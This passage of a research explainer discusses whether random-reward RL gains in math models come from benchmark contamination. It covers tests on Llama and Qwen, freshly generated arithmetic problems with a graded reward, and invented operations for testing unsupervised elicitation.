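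Llama's training data may contain some benchmark problems, however. Given the first 80% of a problem, Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 problems but only 5.0% of those in LiveMathBench. Either its training data included some of the older MATH-500 problems or their endings are easier to guess. The six benchmarks in this comparison did not include GSM8K or TruthfulQA, so researchers should repeat the test on those two before treating Llama as uncontaminated.

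To avoid leaks altogether, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems. Their program combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into random expressions of 1 to 20 steps, with 1,000 problems of each length. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the longer problems, and rewarding wrong answers ruined the model's performance.

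The contrast supports Wu and colleagues' view that random rewards mostly help Qwen recall leaked answers. The new problems are certainly free of leaks, but they differ from MATH-500 in other ways too. Their answers often have many decimals, which made the usual right-or-wrong reward impractical, so the researchers used a graded one. For a model's answer $a$ and a true answer $b$, it is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min\big(|a-b|,\,1\big) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

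where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 8,586, an answer that is 10% too high still earns 0.45. A rising reward can therefore reflect better estimates as well as more correct answers. Leaked answers also can't explain the gains from random rewards that Mao and colleagues got on newly generated word problems.

Testing unsupervised elicitation on randomly generated arithmetic rules out memorised answers, but not other forms of supervision that pretraining might supply. Although the corpus doesn't contain the particular expressions being tested, it includes many worked sums and remarks about whether sums are right.

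An invented operation would remove more of this help. Suppose $a \oplus b$ means $2a - b$, and the prompt lists results without defining the symbol. Half are correct, such as $7 \oplus 3 = 11$, and the rest are random numbers of similar size. The correct results share a simple rule, so a method could find them even if no one had ever marked such a sum as right or wrong. If the wrong results instead followed an equally simple rule, such as $a + 2b$, nothing in the list would indicate which group was correct, and the task would be as impossible as the one with the poems.
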